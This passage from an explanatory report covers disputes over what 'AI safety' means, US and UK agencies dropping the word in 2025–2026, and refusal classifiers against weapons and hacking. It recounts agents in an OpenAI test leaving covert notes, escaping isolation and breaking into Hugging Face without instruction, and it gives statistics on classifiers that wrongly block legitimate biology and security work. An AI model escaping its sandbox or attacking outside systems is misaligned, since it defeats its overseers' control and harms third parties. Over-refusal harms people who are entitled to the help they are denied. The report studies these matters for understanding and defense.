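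Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one they use in practice. Many safety researchers would accept the wide definition if shown it, but still treat research on bias as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They don't try to settle which is historically correct.

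Their first reason is that the wide concept makes connections easier to see. Interpretability research might expose a model that deceives its testers or one that discriminates for reasons its answers don't reveal. Casper had made a similar point about shared tools in his reply to Christiano. Their second reason is that people should judge each attempt to reduce harm on its merits, without first asking whether it belongs to the right field. A field's boundaries affect what its members read, who gets funding and which experts politicians invite, so a narrow definition can exclude people before anyone has heard their case.

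A sociotechnical approach studies a machine together with the people and institutions around it. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued for this approach to AI safety in *Science*, under the title "AI safety on whose terms?" In the passage that Albergotti quotes, they pointed to research on how people, when unrestrained, use powerful digital technology to gain money and influence even if this harms democracy or other people's rights. They concluded that protecting people against this was part of making advanced AI safe. On this view, a model could pass every laboratory test and still be unsafe if a police force trusts its face-recognition matches too much.

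Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people it affects. They also criticise "ethics" as a label for the other side, because protecting future generations is an ethical position too. They doubt that there are two sides, since people on both supposed sides want outside scrutiny of companies and support many of the same rules.

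Supporters of a wide meaning disagree about what should unify the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want AI safety to be a branch of technological safety, like aviation, medical and nuclear safety, partly because people who reject predictions of extinction might otherwise resist safety measures altogether. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the tendency to treat AI safety as safety engineering is unfortunate. Engineering tests for faulty parts, such as brakes, can't show whether one company has gained too much power.

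Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is also very easy to satisfy, because it depends on the researcher's aim. Under it, someone who improves a model's arithmetic so that hospitals give fewer wrong doses is doing AI safety, and so is almost anyone who improves a medical chatbot. Ren and colleagues wanted to reserve the term for goals that researchers can measurably separate from making models more capable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that researchers can count weak projects as part of a field and still rank them low. That is fair, but a donor or an official would then learn very little from the label.

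### Different names for different problems

In the dispute of March 2024, Yudkowsky objected to broad definitions because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". The benchmarks are better evidence for this than he offered at the time. More capable models scored higher on tests of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but also on questions about common misconceptions, so anyone who says "safety" is rising or falling has to specify which they mean. The tolerable rate of failure is also far lower for help with a pathogen than for insults.

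This shows that the problems need separate names, measurements and probably separate experts, but not that extinction researchers should keep the word "safety". Cancer and toothache have different names, specialists and survival rates, yet both belong to medicine. Everyone could use "AI safety" for the whole field without conflicting with Yudkowsky's argument, as long as no one reported a result under that name alone.

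Nelson's case for giving the term a broad meaning is stronger than her claim that it always had one. Albergotti reports that a small group concerned with catastrophe used the term for most of the preceding decade, and that people who studied bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. The co-authorship figures show that much of this separation lasted into the 2020s. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found great variety in the older research, but mostly in the technical faults it covered, with little about rights or democracy. An earlier narrow meaning would not weaken a good reason for adopting a wide one now.

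The two groups also quarrel over attention. Critics of extinction research have complained that it "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", and Yudkowsky suspected researchers on bias of trying to smother his own subject. Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathises with the safety side, points out that attention to one subject need not reduce attention to the other. One early study found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after warnings of extinction were widely reported in spring 2023. In an experiment, people who had read such warnings became more supportive of action on present harms. He admits that neither result is conclusive and that the first could have many causes, including the popularity of ChatGPT. But they give little support to the idea that one group can gain only at the other's expense.

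Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark as a practical way to bring the groups together. It would test whether a model can resist jailbreaks and treat demographic groups fairly at the same time. This could show whether fixing one problem worsens the other, as OpenAI found when removing sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data led the model to draw fewer women. The benchmark would have to report the two results separately, because a combined score would let a model offset unfair treatment by refusing more requests.

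## Governments drop or narrow the word "safety", 2025–2026

While academics debated how much "AI safety" should cover, officials in Washington and London removed "safety" from their institutions' names. They mostly cited bias, free speech or innovation. But the institutions worked largely on risks from weapons and hacking, so the stated reasons often don't explain what the changes did.

### The repeal of Biden's order and Vance's speech

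Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement three days later, according to GovCIO's *Trump Signs AI EO to Reorient Federal Tech Approach*. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the new order, does not contain the word "safety", and "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order. Trump wrote that American AI must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

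Trump's repeal of Biden's order cancelled rules that addressed both meanings of "AI safety". Biden had put the equity provisions and the reporting rules for the largest models in different parts of the order, so Trump could have cancelled one and kept the other. He complained of ideological bias and barriers to innovation, but gave no specific reason why companies should no longer have to report that a model could copy itself.

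"I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", Vice-President Vance told the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025 (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He had come to talk about opportunity, and thought that such conferences were usually too risk-averse. The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as American technological leadership, light regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and growth that helps workers.

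Vance seems to have used "AI safety" in the Bletchley sense, since he mentioned that an earlier summit had that title. He dismissed AI safety as timidity and treated censorship as a separate danger. MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative group that monitors the media, nonetheless described the speech as a rejection of global censorship.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the new name to a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But in the same press release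 Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Kyle and Hogarth could both be right if bias had never been a large part of the work. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, recalled that the institute had set out to tackle weapons and the possible loss of control of a superintelligence, which supports Hogarth. The government's published definition of AI safety had been much broader, so the new name was closer to the mandate. The change came soon after Vance's speech and may also have been meant to please Washington, though Kyle did not give that as a reason.

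The new mandate still covers some moderation topics alongside catastrophic risk. Trust and safety teams routinely handle fraud and child sexual abuse, and Kyle gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. He dropped the politically contested parts of moderation and kept the parts that deal with plain crimes.

Loss of control nearly disappeared from the announcement, and every danger in the press release comes from a person who means harm. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, and cited the Bengio report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". He said the government could not ignore them, and repeated the point in a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Britain therefore kept loss of control in the mandate, but under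 the word "security", which Lin and colleagues reserve for protection against deliberate attackers.

Critics who cared about bias objected straight away. UKTN (2025) reported that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" and accused the department of downgrading its ethical standards. In LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025), other experts complained of a pivot from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute (2025) worried about the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, because it thought military use of frontier models would create its own security risks.

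Kyle answered the first complaint in his letter to Onwurah, saying his department would address bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. This division of labour was reasonable and close to what Albergotti had recommended when he made his comparison to OSHA. But it put bias researchers at a disadvantage, because the institute was the part of government with the staff to test the newest models.

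### American research agreements and a new name

In early March 2025 the American AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sent a revised research agreement to the consortium of outside organisations it worked with. *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, a copy of a Wired report, describes the changes. The old agreement had encouraged members to find and fix discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth, and had mentioned tools for tracing where content came from and labelling AI-generated material. Officials removed the passage on tracing and labelling and asked members to work on ideological bias to promote "human flourishing and economic competitiveness", a phrase very close to one in Trump's January order.

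In the new agreement, the officials replaced work on unequal treatment of groups with work on political slant. Both are kinds of bias, and a fair chatbot should pass tests for both.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but gave no example. The statement asks the centre to sign voluntary testing agreements with companies, to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to examine foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour and "malign foreign influence".

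Lutnick's reason does not fit that list well, because testing whether a model helps with chemical weapons does not censor anyone. He repeated Andreessen's mistake of December 2022 but kept the tests that it might have led him to end. He did not say that the centre would stop working on bias, but he gave it no work on discrimination. The centre still checks some political content. For example, it measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

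Readers of the statement disagreed about how much had changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, found a contradiction in Lutnick's promises to uphold national security standards and to free innovators from "these standards". A month later, Carvao argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

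MacKenzie is right about weapons and hacking, and Carvao has a point about the longer term because of the word "demonstrable". Testers can demonstrate today that a model writes working attack code, but nobody can demonstrate that a future model will escape control, and waiting for proof before testing for that would be too late.

### The Action Plan and the definition of "woke AI"

Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. They told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. They also wanted the government to test the most capable models for national-security risks and fund research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems. The plan therefore dropped the vocabulary of bias research but kept a good deal of catastrophic-risk research. When the White House summarized the plan a year later in *President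 Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it mentioned only the call to remove "onerous regulations".

On the same day Trump signed an order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing. He told the audience that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The text, which the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) prints in full, does not define "woke". It defines what diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) includes "in the AI context":

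- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how races or sexes appear in a model's output
- building in concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

OpenAI's 2022 adjustment to pictures of chief executives would probably count as manipulation under the order's definition of DEI. But bias researchers also try to prevent the last item in that definition. A chatbot that gave women more timid career advice than men would meet the definition, although few of the order's supporters would call it woke.

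Trump's examples included Gemini's images of the founding fathers and a chatbot that would not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. He called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", applying to chatbots' politics a word that his opponent Kamala Harris had used for one man's loss of health cover.

Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can satisfy the second principle partly by disclosing the model's background instructions, so it is less strict than the order's title suggests. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach, the agency can end the contract and charge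 it for removing the model. Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems and wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately.

The budget office missed its 120-day deadline for writing guidance by about three weeks. *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) described the guidance as a seven-page memo that relied on transparency requirements.

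This order separates the subjects more clearly than the January repeal or Lutnick's statement did. It deals with political content and bias and does not address testing for weapons and hacking risks.

### Summits, networks and a consortium

The international summits dropped the word "safety" gradually. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in 2023, South Korea the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, France the AI Action Summit in 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in 2026. Each later host wanted a wider agenda than Britain's, and the title no longer included "safety" when Vance spoke at the French summit. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the Paris declaration, which Britain said did not deal adequately with national security.

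The safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024. In December 2025 its members replaced "safety" in the network's name with a description of their methods. NIST removed the word from its consortium's name in May 2026. It said the new name reflected broader goals, including measurement, standards, security and "economically beneficial adoption", and that much of the earlier work would continue. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, noted that this was the second time in about a year that NIST had removed the word.

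| Old name | New name | Date | Stated reason | Work dropped | Work kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 | Focus on serious risks with security implications | Bias, freedom of speech | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, loss of control |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 | "Censorship and regulations" | None announced, but no mention of discrimination or loss of control | Tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks |
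| AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul, Action and Impact Summits | 2024–2026 | Hosts chose wider themes | Safety as the main subject | International meetings on AI |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 | Emphasis on the science of testing | None announced | Joint work on testing models |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | May 2026 | Broader goals | Tracing and labelling of AI content, cut in 2025 | Chemical and biological security |

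The consortium still covered bias and chemical and biological security after it dropped "safety" from its name. NIST said it was restarting the chemical and biological security group from the consortium's earlier incarnation, and a list from the standards body ANSI (2026) includes a group titled "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations".

### What happened to the tests

Britain and the United States both kept testing for weapons and hacking risks after they dropped the word "safety", but they handled bias and loss of control differently. Kyle said the institute would not work on bias, named the programmes that would, and told Parliament that it would still consider dangers from the models themselves. Lutnick left both subjects out of CAISI's task list, while the Action Plan provided some research money for loss of control. A British letter therefore sets out who is responsible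 for each problem, whereas working this out for the United States requires reading several documents.

In June 2026 Trump partly reversed his repeal, seventeen months earlier, of Biden's AI reporting rules. GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models* reported that a new order would let the government preview powerful models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump wrote that advanced AI made the country stronger but introduced "new national security considerations". Biden's rules had rested on a similar idea, which Trump's order presented under the word "security".

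Krueger thinks that the Trump administration exploited the confusion of safety with wokeness. He adds in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that later studies found chatbots biased against conservatives, which made bias a concern for both parties. The American documents support that last point, because officials removed references to discrimination from the research agreement and added references to ideological bias.

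His account of motive fits Lutnick's statement better than it fits Kyle's. It explains the reason Lutnick gave, but not why he kept testing for biological and chemical weapons.

### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump also replaced the term "AI" in government use with "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said at the launch of the Action Plan that he disliked the word "artificial". On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that American documents would say "Super Intelligence" from then on, and a State Department official passed the instruction to diplomats. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use "SI" in place of "AI" and not to acknowledge the older term (text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super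 Intelligence'*).

Trump objected that "artificial" understated what the technology could do. The Hindustan Times suggested that he also wanted to improve the technology's reputation, and cited a poll in which 71% of people preferred stricter guardrails. Hendrix connected the change to Trump's wish to look dominant.

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever American law already counts as artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, including email spam filters. An American official who wants to warn about superintelligence in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's sense now has to use another word or explain which sense they mean. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts considered the new term more aspirational than accurate.

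The same day, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The monitoring should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.

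That last promise concerns a danger Lutnick had left out, that a model might break into a system without anyone asking it to and with no outside attacker behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed such incidents. The summaries of the accord include nothing about hate speech, discrimination or political balance, so the signatories separated catastrophic risk from content moderation about as clearly as Yudkowsky could have wanted. They still used the word "safety", though. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes their promise to meet regularly to improve "the safety of their systems".

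The accord is weak because compliance is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which is closer to Vance's emphasis on opportunity than to the Bletchley summit's focus on safety.

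China has not adopted the term "super intelligence". When the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold talks, the U.S. announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Neither name includes "safety" or "security".

Agencies have since been changing their names. The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 and said that existing programmes would continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Marine Corps had already told its staff that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use would stay the same under the new name.

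The legal meaning could still change. Trump gave his science adviser until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress that reflects the abilities of the newest systems. A definition limited to those systems would be close to what the British organisers of the Bletchley summit meant by "frontier AI". If Congress keeps the present definition, the same legal term will still cover both spam filters and machines that nobody can control.

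## Refusals used against weapons and cyberattacks, 2025–2026

While the US and UK governments were renaming their AI safety institutes, AI companies found a new use for refusals, the part of moderation users complained about most. In May 2025, companies began relying on refusals to keep people from getting serious help with biological weapons, and in 2026 they began doing the same for cyberattacks.

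### How a company builds a weapons filter

In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes a defense aimed mainly at "universal" jailbreaks, those that get past a model's refusals on nearly every question in a subject. They reasoned that an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need a long series of detailed, correct answers and could not check them, so one leaked answer would help much less than a jailbreak that worked every time.

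Anthropic starts with a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, forbidden requests include help with buying, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, while permitted requests include listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. The permitted examples matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples may learn to flag the whole subject.

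Next, a language model without refusal training writes example questions and answers for both lists. Software translates and rephrases the examples so that the classifier does not depend on particular wording, and the researchers add harmless conversations from outside contractors.

They then train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer while the model is still writing it. After each token *t*, the second classifier estimates

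*p*ₜ = *P*(the whole answer will be harmful | the first *t* tokens),

and the system stops the answer as soon as *p*ₜ passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more dangerous answers and more innocent ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, but nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a milder version and tested it on automated attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the success rate of those attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The milder version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7% more computing. This low refusal rate does not apply to the prototype that the invited testers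 attacked.

### The first deployments

Anthropic put such classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution. The company had not established that the model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or use a weapon of mass destruction, but it could no longer rule this out.

The filters covered only biological weapons at first. Anthropic sorted uses into forbidden ones, clearly acceptable ones, and a middle group that might be legitimate but could also help an attacker. Slower, more accurate programs checked conversations afterwards, and vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. In its shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said it was not trying to hide single facts that anyone could look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent.

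OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also describes the safeguards as precautionary. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on companies' safety claims, said the safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time, because OpenAI had previously argued that its models were too weak to be dangerous and now argued that the safeguards made this one safe.

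OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weaponisation and to give only general answers on risky biology that also has good uses. It also ran a two-stage monitor on all of the product's traffic. A fast classifier flagged anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model then sorted the answers by category of risk. Specialists in biological threats helped review suspicious accounts, and OpenAI could ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

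OpenAI reported that the monitor's fast classifier caught 96.0% of the relevant material (its recall) and that 73.7% of what it flagged was relevant (its precision). The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples, and 64.7% of its alarms were correct. OpenAI had chosen those examples for their difficulty, and some had fooled an earlier version. The company said it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous material. It soon applied similar safeguards to GPT-5, its next main model, and again described the decision as precautionary.

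The extra computing required then fell sharply. Sharma and colleagues had claimed that their system was practical to deploy, but a year later the successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), described that system's refusal rate and computing requirements as having "limited the deployment viability". In the new system, a probe that needs very little computing reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%, and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

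### A million conversations

Even a rate that low produces mostly false alarms, because very few users want to make a weapon. Suppose a company handles a million conversations, of which ten come from people seriously seeking such help. Its classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. The share of blocks that are justified is

9 / (9 + 0.005 × 999,990) ≈ 9 / 5,009 ≈ 0.18%,

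or about one in 560. The table repeats the calculation for a rate ten times higher and one ten times lower.

| Harmless conversations wrongly blocked | Number | Dangerous ones blocked | Share of blocks that are justified | Chance that a harmless user is blocked at least once in 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 9 | 0.02% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 9 | 0.18% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 5% |

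In every row, almost everyone the classifier blocks has done nothing wrong. The nine people who wanted a weapon are unlikely to complain in public, and an attack that never happens leaves no evidence, so users can see the classifier's mistakes but not its successes.

Some users trigger more false alarms than others, which the last column doesn't account for. If biologists, nurses and toxicologists account for 1% of the conversations and half of the 5,000 false alarms, the classifier wrongly blocks a quarter of their conversations, though the company can still accurately report that it wrongly blocks one conversation in 200 overall.

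Human review also takes a lot of specialists' time. At five minutes per block, the middle row would need 417 hours and the bottom row 42, which is one reason to keep improving a classifier that already catches most of the danger. Many people would still accept 5,000 wrong refusals to prevent one epidemic.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers to flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that some of the requests would be harmless. Claude Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards, went to a small group of security specialists and operators of important infrastructure.

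*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside tester that compares models, saw a higher rate, with Fable falling back to Opus on about 8% of its test tasks. Developers who connected to the model directly got only a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

Biologists were affected most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. Good and bad projects are hard to separate because they can involve the same work. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. By August Anthropic had rewritten the rules with more detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms and laboratory results now go through,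 but questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still do not unless the user has verified access.

Refusals that a model learns in training can be just as imprecise. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless biological sequences it was given to screen. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with all of them. A refusal from Sonnet was therefore some evidence of danger, but a laboratory that rejected every sequence Sonnet refused would have discarded more than a third of the harmless ones.

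*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, defends the safeguards by arguing that without them, Anthropic would not have released Fable at all, and users would have had Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good answer to most complaints from ordinary users. It is less convincing for people defending computer systems, who may need the strongest model because attackers have a strong one too.

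Defenders and attackers also ask for much the same things. OpenAI added cyber safeguards to its general-purpose models in March 2026, starting with GPT-5.4, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, and offers "trusted access" to approved defenders. That autumn, intruders spent two days attacking OpenCode, an open-source project. According to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, leading AI models at first helped the project's staff investigate, then refused once the staff uploaded possibly malicious code. OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to continue investigating.

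In November a software developer described a smaller case in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). He had asked Claude to look for security problems in his own product. It found one with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it from continuing. To get an exemption, he writes, he would have to wait several working days, give up any special arrangement on data retention, and provide a copy of his identity document. He adds that criminals don't apply for exemptions, since they can use models without safeguards.

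He is right that the classifiers do nothing about models that people can download and run themselves. They can still delay attackers while the best models are well ahead of the downloadable ones, but that lead may not last. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon match the hacking ability of its own. The case for blocking biology requests seems stronger because a biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory work, which gives the authorities other chances to intervene. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* cites RAND, an American research organisation, which recommends combining restricted access with checks on the chemicals and other ingredients a weapon-maker would need.

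### The Hugging Face intrusion

All these safeguards deal with people's requests. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had reduced its models' refusals on hacking and left off the classifiers that customers' versions have, to measure the most the models could do. The models were supposed to work in isolation, without general internet access.

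OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May. Agents meant to work separately had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and some had reached the internet through it. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July after it broke down, but those in charge of the repair did not yet understand what the notes meant, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

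The tests encouraged persistence. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Over several days they used exposed passwords and unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, where they took some private data. Most of them already had the hidden code but kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the break-in gained them nothing.

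Three weeks after the break-in began, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The reasoning that OpenAI published in August contradicts this for at least some agents. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky but served the goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. A few agents called the activity unethical and declined to join.

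Switching off refusals seems to have contributed to the incident. When OpenAI later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls in place, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. But the original request was harmless, so a classifier that blocked it would have stopped a legitimate test. The agents made the dangerous decisions much later, without a user's instruction.

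Monitoring the models' written reasoning would have helped more. OpenAI already had monitors that check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not using them on these tests. It later found that they would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. They check whether a model is keeping to its task, whereas a weapons filter checks whether a person should get an answer. Some agents also refused to join the attack, but they relied on their own judgement, and enough of the others judged differently for the attack to succeed.

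*ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's 2025 safeguards, had already criticised the company for saying nothing about misalignment. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI described the episode as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the signals that OpenAI missed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. The evidence about what OpenAI missed in May and June therefore comes mainly from the company itself.

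### What moderation contributed

Most parts of a weapons filter are ordinary trust and safety tools. OpenAI scored answers about hate speech and biology with the same measure, "not_unsafe", the share of answers that followed its policy. ChatGPT Agent scored 92.6% on difficult conversations about non-violent hate and 87.9% on biology prompts that specialists wrote to defeat it. A monitor was meant to catch the remaining 12.1%.

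Content moderation seems to have contributed procedures more than expertise. Anthropic credits biosecurity specialists with helping it work out how an attacker might use a model, and it borrowed from computer security the idea of paying outsiders to find flaws. Alignment and interpretability researchers also contributed, since the low-compute probe works by reading a model's internal activity. Anthropic did the work because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is about catastrophic risk.

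Content moderation has also borrowed from catastrophic-risk research. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a general-purpose moderation classifier built from a written constitution and meant to allow material in contexts such as journalism, victim support and historical discussion. Casper argued in 2022 that work on present harms would produce tools for larger ones. These filters support his argument, though in this case some of the tools came from people working on the larger harms.

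### What a blocked user can tell

When a Fable user's request triggers a classifier, another model answers, and the user sees a notice and a label naming that model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the four subjects that can cause a switch: hacking, biology, copying the model, and some work on building advanced AI. Politics and offensive language are not on the list, so a user who reads the page can tell that a switch was not a judgement on their opinions.

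The notice does not always make clear what caused the switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger one. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. According to Silicon Canals, users initially got no notice of the restriction on AI research, and the model gave them worse help. Anthropic now says users will be able to see that restriction.

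Refusals that come from training are harder to identify because no separate program labels them. A chatbot that declines to write a partisan poem and one that declines to explain a laboratory method may both politely say they can't help. OpenAI's method of giving general answers to risky questions can also leave users unsure whether the model is withholding details or doesn't have them.

The reasons for bans can be just as unclear. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had banned a man's account under its cyber abuse rules after he used its coding tool to examine Samsung televisions. Some owners examine their televisions to remove advertisements and tracking, but there was no evidence that this had triggered the restrictions. An OpenAI engineer said such blocks were largely accidental and that the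 company was fixing them.

A clear label helps only with misunderstanding. The developer who wanted to repair his own product was furious even though he knew which safeguard had stopped him and why it existed.

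## Whether conservative critics separate the two meanings, 2025–2026

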